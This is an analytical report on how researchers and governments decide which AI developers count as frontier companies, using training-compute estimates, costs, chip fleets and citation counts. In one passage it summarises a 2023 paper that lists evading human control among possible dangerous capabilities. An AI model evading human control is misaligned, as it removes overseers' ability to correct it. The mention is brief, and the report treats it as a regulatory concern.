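# Which AI developers count as frontier companies: the tests researchers use and the firms they include

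## What is a frontier AI company, and how have researchers picked them?

A frontier AI company is a developer that people consider one of those building the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are on nearly every list of such companies. Beyond those three, the lists differ a lot, and nobody has the authority to decide which companies belong. So anyone who studies, ranks or regulates "the leading AI companies" has to adopt an inclusion rule, which is a stated or unstated test for which companies to cover.

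British officials produced four different lists in about seven months. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release of October 2023, lists six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, a minister's statement to the UK Parliament listed seven, adding the start-up Inflection. The UK government (2023) listed ten industry participants at the summit, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately and including two younger firms, Mistral AI and xAI. In May 2024, the UK government announced sixteen signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a second summit in Seoul, among them Samsung Electronics, IBM and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The lists record who published a policy, attended a meeting or signed a document,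 so the increase from six names to sixteen does not show that the number of frontier companies nearly tripled.

Writers outside government often count fewer companies. In *Second Key Update*, a supplement to an international scientific report on AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) refer to "three leading AI developers" and name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in a footnote. However, they also count at least twelve companies with a published framework for managing frontier risks. The US policy group ARI still wrote of "the three leading developers" in its 2026 paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of firms producing frontier systems at five to ten in the United States alone.

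### Models, training runs and FLOP

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls a model general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks. A narrow model does one thing, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The report also distinguishes models from systems. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The difference matters when comparing companies, because chatbot ratings apply to systems, while estimates of training cost usually apply to a single model.

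To train a model, developers start with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, show the model examples, and let an algorithm change the weights to reduce its mistakes. A training run fits one model in this way. The most expensive stage has usually been pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

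Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. This is the total for the whole run, whereas operations per second measures the speed of a chip. (Ball and Ramakrishnan mistakenly give a threshold for total training compute in operations per second.) A run of 10^25 FLOP involves ten trillion trillion operations, and 10^26 is ten times that. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need around 3,200 years to complete 10^26 of them, and 100,000 such chips at full speed would need about twelve days. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on a legal blog, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading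 system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which alone keeps the number of candidates fairly small.

### Frontier models and frontier companies

"Frontier" can describe a model or a company, and a list of frontier models does not convert neatly into a list of frontier companies. A model is at the frontier relative to other models on a given date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives two definitions, for different purposes, in neighbouring footnotes. Under the first, a model is frontier if it scores higher on an index of general capability than any model released before it. Under the second, it only has to beat the same company's earlier models. Every developer has a frontier model under the second definition, even one far behind the rest, so a company's use of the term "frontier model" is not evidence that it is a frontier company.

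Unlike a model, a company does not stop being frontier as soon as a rival releases something better, at least as most people use the word. Some definitions therefore allow for a lag. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, admits members on the basis of general-purpose models that outperform everything else "widely deployed for at least 12 months", so a model can qualify even if many newer ones beat it. The Forum's *Our mission* explains that it deliberately chose a definition wider than the current state of the art to include more of the firms that could contribute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly includes models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the best across a broad suite of benchmarks.

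Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulators should target companies rather than individual models. They give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024 alongside its larger o1. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little training compute to meet the threshold in a California bill of that year. A rule that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered it. They add that some risks, such as careless handling of algorithmic secrets or sabotage by an insider, are not tied to any one model. Their argument is about law, but it also applies to research. Someone studying how firms behave needs to treat the company as the unit of study, and then decide how much its standing should depend on its current best model.

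### How "frontier AI" entered policy language

The phrase "frontier AI" is older than the policy debate. *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public, traces "frontier technology" back to at least 1955, in a discussion of guided missiles, and finds "frontier AI" in news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted researchers to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". "Frontier" then meant advanced and did not particularly suggest danger.

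In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for what it called frontier AI models. It defined these as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The definition excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones. The paper suggested a very large amount of training compute as a first test for identifying candidates, but acknowledged that its definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

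Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. By September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in October it made frontier AI the subject of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI differently, as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This standard is relative, so some model always meets it. The July definition depends instead on whether a model could have dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models then in use did not yet appear to have these capabilities, and advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. If the next generation had turned out to lack them too, even the most advanced model might not have counted as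 a frontier model under the July definition.

The new vocabulary had critics from the start. Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation, complained before the summit that ministers had let the industry set the agenda, and attributed the term to OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, replied that the first proper definition he could find came from the July paper, most of whose authors worked outside OpenAI. Both had a point. OpenAI did not invent the phrase, but three of the paper's six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the first organisation with "frontier" in its name was an industry body that four companies set up. A researcher who takes a list of frontier companies from such sources is relying partly on the companies' own view of who belongs on it.

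US and EU lawmakers adopted other names for categories similar to frontier AI, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that these names are not synonyms. *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, a white paper by Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (November 2026), still found no single accepted definition. It sorted existing definitions by criterion: capability relative to other models, capability together with risk, and training compute. It also recorded the view that the term is hype, which draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.

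### A study of three companies, and its footnotes

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers only three leading companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The study, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was meant to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for safety research that companies would do anyway. It sorts the three companies' papers on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024 by topic. The corrected version includes 80 papers.

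The reasons are mostly in two footnotes. Footnote 4 defines "AI companies" as companies developing AI systems, with a particular focus on those whose models "require computation worth tens of millions of dollars to train". The stated reason for this focus is that many experts link the most severe risks to such models. The footnote gives the three firms as examples, so others may also fit the description.

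Footnote 10 of the paper gives four reasons for choosing these three firms. They had carried out the largest publicly known training runs. They were among the companies with the most citations in AI research. They seemed at the time to have the best chatbots, based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The fourth reason relies on other researchers' usage, since they already referred to the three as the primary companies working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The footnote acknowledges that Meta, Microsoft and the parts of Google outside DeepMind "would be relevant by some of these criteria", but the paper does not specify which firm meets which criterion, or how many a firm would have to meet.

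These grounds support the modest claim that the three are "arguably the leading developers of advanced AI". The authors do not present this as a formal definition. Making "leading developer" measurable would have required a cut-off for each of the four grounds and a rule for combining them. The study does set a rule for attributing papers, counting one as a company's own if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 but ran a second AI group, Google Brain, until it merged the two in April 2023, and the study leaves out Brain's papers from before the merger.

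### Capability, influence and potential for harm

The four grounds relate to different properties. Chatbot quality is fairly direct evidence of capability, meaning what a company's models can do. Citations are evidence of influence on research, meaning how much other people build on the work of the company's staff. Training compute is an input to capability, and in footnote 4 it is also a proxy for potential harm, meaning the damage a company's models could do through misuse or accident. Peer usage could reflect any of these properties, or just habit.

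A company can rank high on one of these properties and low on another. It may have an excellent model but publish little, for commercial or security reasons, and Delaney and colleagues list several such reasons as a limitation of counting papers. A large laboratory may also publish widely cited papers while its chatbot trails those of its competitors. Harm depends on a model's capability, but also on who can use it and for what. Anyone can download an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily, so it may pose risks that a somewhat stronger model available only through a company's own interface does not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes similar distinctions among possible thresholds for regulation. It classes a test of whether a model can identify software vulnerabilities as a threshold on the model and a count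 of its commercial users as a threshold on its impact, and it treats the cost of development and the size of the developer as further separate categories.

The property used to pick frontier companies should depend on what the list is for. The literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* cites a finding by Murdick and others that the definition of "AI research" affects which metrics are used, and so which country or laboratory seems to be ahead. Delaney and colleagues wanted leading developers in their study because such firms are well placed to do safety research and because the research is especially relevant to them. The first reason supports picking firms by capability and resources, and the second supports picking them by potential for harm. Neither is an obvious reason to use citations, although a firm with many widely cited researchers is presumably better placed to do safety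 research.

The choice of three companies was a judgement made in September 2024, based partly on older evidence. The evidence on training runs and citations came from a single analysis that Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch published in November 2023, and the evidence for the AGI label came from a paper from the same year. Chatbot rankings change faster than the other grounds for the choice. Each ground can be rechecked separately, starting with the size of the training runs.

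## Which companies does a training-compute test select?

Delaney and colleagues' first reason for choosing Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI was that the three had carried out the largest publicly known training runs. Companies rarely publish the size of a run, so this reason depends on outside estimates, many of them from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,500 models.

### Estimating the size of a run

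Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for that database, describes three methods for cases where a developer has not published a figure. The preferred method is to count operations. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a language model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

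training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

For example, a model with 400 billion parameters that goes through 15 trillion tokens once needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation, so a large parameter count does not necessarily mean a large amount of training compute. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. To calculate its training compute, one would need to know how many parameters are active for each token and how much data Moonshot used.

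The second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip, and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Utilisation in large runs is typically 30–50%, because chips sit idle while data moves from memory or between chips. For instance, OpenAI reported that training an image model called iGPT-L took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, and Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

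When neither a model's design nor its training hardware is known, researchers can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. They fit a curve to the scores and training compute of models where they know both, then find the amount of compute that would match the model's scores. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark performance, since the estimates already assume a relationship between the two. Similarly, if a company meets a compute threshold for inclusion only because its model scored well, it has passed a test of capability rather than compute.

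Estimates of training compute have wide margins of error. Epoch AI grades its estimates by the range it expects, with 90% confidence, to contain the true value: within a factor of 3 for "confident", 10 for "likely", and about 31 for "speculative". Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, for which it had only second-hand reports of the training hardware and duration.

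### From FLOP to dollars

To compare a run with the "tens of millions of dollars" in Delaney and colleagues' footnote, divide its FLOP by the work one chip does in an hour and multiply by the hourly price:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. The smaller run would cost $11 million at 50% utilisation and $19 million at 30%.

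Two dollars an hour is now on the low side. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an hourly price of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October 2026 and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. At those prices, 10^25 FLOP costs $19 million or $25 million, and 10^26 costs roughly $190 million or $250 million. The market has also been unstable. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

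Rental prices are also a poor guide to what a company pays if it owns its chips, as Google largely does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers FLOP a more attractive measure than monetary cost because cost is hard to compare between developers. Still, the conversion suggests that the footnote's "tens of millions of dollars" begins somewhere around 10^25 FLOP.

### The 2023 estimates behind the choice of three

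The evidence on training runs comes from *Who is leading in AI?* by Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), which also compares companies' research publications. They estimated that GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest run known at the time. Google's PaLM 2 followed at 7 × 10^24 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude 2 at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which they thought would make it the third largest run to date. They wrote that Meta had "consistently trailed behind the frontier". Meta came closest in May 2022, when its largest run was, by their estimate, one-sixth the size of the leader's.

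The developers of the top three runs thus match the three companies in the later study, with two qualifications. Cottier and colleagues counted DeepMind separately from Google's other laboratories and credited PaLM 2 to Google, so PaLM 2 supports including Google DeepMind only if the merged laboratory gets credit for Google's earlier work. Claude 2's training run was also a fifth the size of GPT-4's, so Anthropic in 2023 was only slightly closer to the leader than Meta had been a year earlier.

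The error margins are much larger than that difference. With a factor of 31 either way, training GPT-4 could have taken anywhere from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the estimates for both of the other models. The 2023 figures are reasonable evidence that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all trained very large models, but they only weakly support separating Anthropic from Meta.

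Google's laboratories led in training compute for much of the 2010s, until OpenAI, founded in 2015, overtook them. The compute used in the largest training runs at both OpenAI and Meta grew about a million-fold in six years.

### How a fixed line ages

With growth like that, any fixed threshold of money or compute soon stops identifying the leaders. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Their cost model covered hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff. At that rate, costs would grow about seven-fold in the two and a quarter years between September 2024, when Delaney and colleagues published their study, and December 2026. A $20 million threshold set in 2024 would therefore have to be about $140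 million today to be equally selective. Across the confidence interval, the increase ranges from about five-fold to thirteen-fold.

It is unclear whether the trend has held. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the threshold would have to rise about seventeen-fold, to some $340 million. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) had already reported growth equivalent to 2.8-fold a year for the largest models.

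However, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to find that the inflation-adjusted cost of the most expensive training run to date has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, roughly doubling each year. The increase may look small partly because GPT-4 was a high starting point, with nearly three times the compute of its nearest rival. Data may also be missing, because companies publish least about the most expensive recent runs. A sevenfold increase since 2024 is a fair working figure, but the true one could be quite a bit lower or more than twice as high.

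A threshold set in FLOP goes out of date even faster than one set in dollars. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020, or about 37-fold over the same two and a quarter years. Compute has grown faster than cost because better chips have raised computing performance per dollar by about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost by 1.49 gives a little over five-fold growth in compute.

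Ranking models by training compute is one way around the problem. Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released, so the threshold rises as the largest training runs grow. But a ranking admits ten models however far the tenth is behind the first, and a single company can take several of the places. Epoch also keeps a fixed category of "large-scale" models, those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Training a model at that threshold now costs as little as $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

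### How many firms spend tens of millions now?

Nobody seems to publish a count of the companies that have spent tens of millions of dollars on one training run. Longterm Wiki, summarising Epoch AI's data, reports that more than 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, but several of them may belong to one company.

A rough count can start with the five American developers whose computing power Epoch AI tracks: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok). The smallest of these, SpaceXAI, had chips equivalent to about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025. One-twentieth of that computing power could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under ten days, so all five clearly pass.

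Microsoft and Amazon probably pass too. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You of Epoch AI says he knows little about the scale of their in-house work on frontier models, but thinks it could be considerable given the size of the two firms. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic alone was earning at an annual rate of $30 billion by the spring of 2026, so a tenth of the combined total is still billions of dollars. Revenue on that scale could cover a $20 million training run, but this does not prove that each of the six has paid for one.

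That makes thirteen companies, not counting European start-ups such as Mistral AI or firms whose main business lies elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues illustrated the phrase "tens of millions of dollars" with three companies, but it now describes about a dozen and perhaps more.

Raising the threshold to keep up with costs makes the test stricter but also harder to apply. A threshold of $140 million or more requires a completed run of about 10^26 FLOP, and most leading companies have not published figures that show whether they meet it. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost $700 million at $2 an hour or $960 million at the October 2026 price for completed rentals. These estimates are close to the forecast in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues,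 2024) that the largest models would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Delaney and colleagues did not include xAI, the company with the largest publicly known run.

### One run or a company's whole computing power

A company's biggest training run is only one use of its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presents estimates of all the compute that the five American developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models to answer users). The estimates are in H100-equivalents, so a Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 counts as 2.3.

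| Developer | Estimate for December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The three companies in the 2024 study rank highest in this table, but there is no obvious reason to set the cutoff at three rather than two or four. The gap between Anthropic and Meta is smaller than the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the intervals for Anthropic and Meta overlap almost entirely.

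SpaceXAI has the largest known training run, Grok 4, but the smallest chip fleet in the comparison. At the speed assumed in the worked example, its whole fleet would need about 24 days to repeat that run, and OpenAI's would need about eight. No company would stop all other work to do this, but the comparison shows that the size of a run depends on how a company uses its chips as well as on how many it has.

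The quality of the evidence differs between companies. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate how many chips the company uses, and got a broadly similar estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. Part of the evidence for Anthropic is an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, but they use many of them for other work, such as choosing advertisements, and Google rents many out. The estimates for their AI laboratories have wide intervals because they depend on guesses about how each parent company divides its chips.

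Chips can also be rented, so their owner may not be the company using them. By November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis had an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the most of any known AI data centre. Anthropic had agreed to rent part of that site and all of the older Colossus 1. A list of frontier companies should count compute by who uses it, because a company that rents out its chips may not be training any models itself.

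The December 2025 ranking may already be out of date. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. It finds that this spending is growing four-fold a year, compared with three-fold for OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in all of 2026, so the two companies are probably much closer than they were.

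The table has no Chinese companies because Epoch AI started with American developers, not because it tested Chinese companies and found them too small. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says that Epoch AI's researchers know the American industry better, and that the project would in principle include developers with less compute if their models were competitive, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI believes that its five companies had the most compute in 2025 and 2026, but using them as a list of frontier companies would mean copying a decision about which developers to study.

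### DeepSeek and the cost of efficient models

The best-known challenge to compute tests came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024, it said training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, far less than people expected for a model of that quality, and many commentators did not believe the figure.

The arithmetic is plausible, because two ways of estimating V3's training compute agree about as closely as can be expected. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, priced at $2 each, on the H800. This chip is a version of the H100 made for export to China, with the same peak speed. At 40% utilisation, that is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

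Much of the argument was about what the $5.6 million covers. DeepSeek counted the rental value of the chips for the official training run and said it had left out earlier research and experiments. Critics compared this figure with the cost of building and staffing a laboratory. Both numbers can be correct, but only DeepSeek's is comparable with the single-run estimates elsewhere in this section.

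A strict test of "tens of millions of dollars" per run would have excluded V3. Yet *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) listed DeepSeek's R1, which was built on V3, as an example of a frontier model alongside OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0. By that standard, the test would have wrongly excluded DeepSeek. Applying it to the company's yearly spending would correct this error. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3, and renting that many for a year at $2 per chip per hour costs about $36 million.

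Defenders of compute tests can also reply that efficiency helps everyone. A company with a hundred times DeepSeek's computing power can use the same methods to train a better model. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on AI, offers some support for this. It reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of training data. But in the chapter's chart of scores on a mathematics competition, OLMo 3 comes last with 78.1%, while the other models all score above 91%. Small, efficient models can get close to the leaders on some tasks without catching up. Whether their developers count as frontier companies depends on how far behind the best a frontier company may be, which compute alone cannot settle.

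### What the final run leaves out

Another objection is that the final training run is a small part of what companies spend on developing models. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other laboratories. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing, and it split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference. If it split the money the same way, R&D cost about $8 billion. A training run that cost as much as Grok 4's, $700 million, would be less than a tenth of that.

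This is a good reason to prefer total research compute to the size of one training run, but the data are hard to get. Of the five laboratories, only OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity over time, and even its split between research and inference comes from reported figures.

Changes in how developers build models make the single-run measure still less informative. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the leading companies have put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and the developer rewards the successful ones. Reasoning models also use more computation when they run, because they work through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year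 for models that do not reason in this way. Some of that progress came from computation that a count of pre-training operations would miss.

Training compute is hard to record consistently, even in careful databases. Epoch AI's main training figure includes pre-training and any earlier model used as a component, while fine-tuning goes in a separate column. Which column a stage belongs in can depend on how the developer describes it. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes similar problems, as does training data written by other models. The small model's compute figure may be low only because it leaves out the compute another developer used to train the larger model.

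Total computing power avoids some of these problems because it includes the chips used for reinforcement learning and inference. But it also counts those used to answer customers' questions, so a company could rise in the table by gaining users without doing more research.

### When companies stop publishing figures

The most capable models are now among the least documented. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The two more reliable methods of estimating training compute require these numbers. Independent researchers can still estimate compute, but they have to rely more on benchmark scores, power supplies and leaked financial figures.

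Missing data affect which companies the test selects, as well as its precision. Delaney and colleagues referred to the largest *publicly known* training runs. That qualification was sensible in 2024, but it now favours companies that more is known about. Grok 4 may well be smaller than recent models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose sizes outsiders do not know. A researcher who applied the wording literally could leave out a company because it had become secretive about its largest models.

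### Compute as a first filter

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by academics at the request of the state's governor, finds three advantages in using training compute to decide whom to regulate. There are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and the firms that operate computing facilities may be able to verify it. The first two advantages help regulators, who can demand figures from developers, more than they help outside researchers. The third is also of limited use to researchers, because cloud providers do not normally publish what their customers run.

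The report raises several of the objections above, including the need to keep updating the threshold and the shift towards computation at the time of use. It adds that different kinds of models, such as text and image models, need very different amounts of compute. It also argues that compute is a weak predictor of risk because it doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or how many people adopt it. This last objection is serious if the list is meant to identify the companies that could do the most harm, but less so if it is meant to identify those with the resources to compete at the frontier.

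The report concludes that compute works best as an easy initial filter for finding developers that deserve closer attention, and should not be used alone. The error margins support this advice. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can still separate OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta from a developer whose largest run cost $100,000, but it cannot reliably rank the first three or show that Meta belongs in a lower class. Only companies near the threshold, as DeepSeek was with V3, need a more careful look.

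## Which companies lead by research citations?

Delaney and colleagues' second reason for choosing their three companies was that all three had among the most citations (references from other papers) in AI research. As with training runs, the evidence comes from the 2023 analysis by Cottier and colleagues, which gives some support for including DeepMind and OpenAI but has no citation figures for Anthropic.

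### How the 2023 analysis counted citations

Cottier and colleagues took their data from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly papers that records where the authors work. They first narrowed the field to 25 companies using two counts: a company's citations among the 100,000 most-cited works on AI and machine learning, and the number of its AI systems that Epoch had listed as notable. They converted both counts to standard scores before adding them, because the thousands of citations would otherwise have made the handful of systems irrelevant.

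A standard score is the distance of a value from the average, measured in standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance from the average):

standard score = (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

In a hypothetical industry, companies average 20,000 citations, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and six notable systems, with a standard deviation of four. Company A has 35,000 citations and four systems, so it scores +1.5 for citations and −0.5 for systems, a total of 1. Company B has 15,000 citations and 12 systems, so it scores −0.5 and +1.5 and ties with A, despite having less than half as many citations.

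Cottier and colleagues say that total citations alone would have excluded OpenAI because it was so small, while notable systems alone would have excluded SenseTime, a Chinese company that had not publicised many of its systems. They call the cut-off of 25 somewhat arbitrary, since scores fall quickly after the top five and differ little among the rest. They then dropped two companies that had made the list because of a single outlier.

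For the remaining 23, they collected AI and machine learning papers from January 2010 to 1 June 2023, including preprints (papers posted before peer review). Removing duplicates left 66,175 publications. Older papers have had more time to attract citations, so the researchers counted only the citations each paper received in its year of publication and the next three years. For papers from 2020 onwards, that period had not ended by June 2023, which put companies with mostly recent work at a disadvantage. A paper by authors at two companies counted in full for both, but only 3.6% of the papers had authors at more than one of the selected companies.

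### Totals and averages give different leaders

Google and Microsoft had the most citations in total. OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had the most relative to their size. The table shows six of the companies. The last column multiplies the number of papers by the average, so it is approximate.

| Company | Papers, 2010–2023 | Average citations per paper | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 10,094 | 43 | 434,000 |
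| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 | 335,000 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 | 186,000 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 | 69,000 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 | 36,000 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 | 20,000 |

Cottier and colleagues also divided each year's citations by the number of people at the company who published that year. OpenAI had 96 citations per author, DeepMind 47, SenseTime 37 and Microsoft 26. OpenAI comes first by this average but last by total citations, behind Baidu, a Chinese search company that is on few lists of frontier developers. Delaney and colleagues did not say which measure they meant by "among the companies with the most citations", so the phrase could refer to quite different groups.

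A third measure in the same analysis, closer to what people usually mean by influence, is how often large language models use each company's innovations. Cottier and colleagues listed 26 technical innovations, such as the Transformer, the design that nearly all these models use. They traced each to the paper that introduced it and checked which ones the ten largest publicly documented models used. Google's innovations appeared 55 times across those models, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times.

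This measure has problems too. It leaves out GPT-4 and PaLM 2 because their developers disclosed too little about them, and it gives companies credit for using their own inventions. Google, DeepMind and Meta built six of the ten models, and OpenAI built none, so all 19 uses of OpenAI's innovations were by other developers. The ranking below Google also depends on what counts as an innovation. Meta would overtake OpenAI if "prompting for in-context learning" (showing a model examples in its instructions) did not count.

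Cottier and colleagues considered citations, innovations and training runs together and singled out Google, OpenAI and Meta. Delaney and colleagues listed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How fragile the counts are

Cottier and colleagues compared OpenAlex's catalogue with OpenAI's website and found that OpenAlex had not linked 82 papers to the company, about half of the final total of 163. Adding these papers raised OpenAI's citations from about 13,000 to 20,000 but cut its citations per author from 163 to 96, because the number of people publishing in an average year rose from 16 to 31.

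Wrongly labelling the AlexNet paper could have had an even larger effect. AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in images, started the modern boom in neural networks in 2012. OpenAlex listed the paper as OpenAI's because a journal reprinted it in 2017, when one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, worked there, although all of them had been at the University of Toronto in 2012. The paper had 18,199 citations, nearly as many as all other OpenAI papers combined. Cottier and colleagues removed it by hand.

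Citation counts for the same papers also differ between databases. For 42,255 papers that Cottier and colleagues could match, Semantic Scholar, another catalogue, listed 1.9 times as many citations as OpenAlex on average. The ratio was 4.2 for OpenAI and 3.6 for DeepMind, but only 1.6 for IBM. Semantic Scholar may be counting some citations twice, so its figures are not necessarily more accurate. Cottier and colleagues kept the OpenAlex data because a correction would only have strengthened their main conclusions, though it could change individual rankings. In a rough calculation, multiplying the totals in the table by these ratios would give OpenAI about 86,000 citations and move it ahead of Baidu, with about 73,000.

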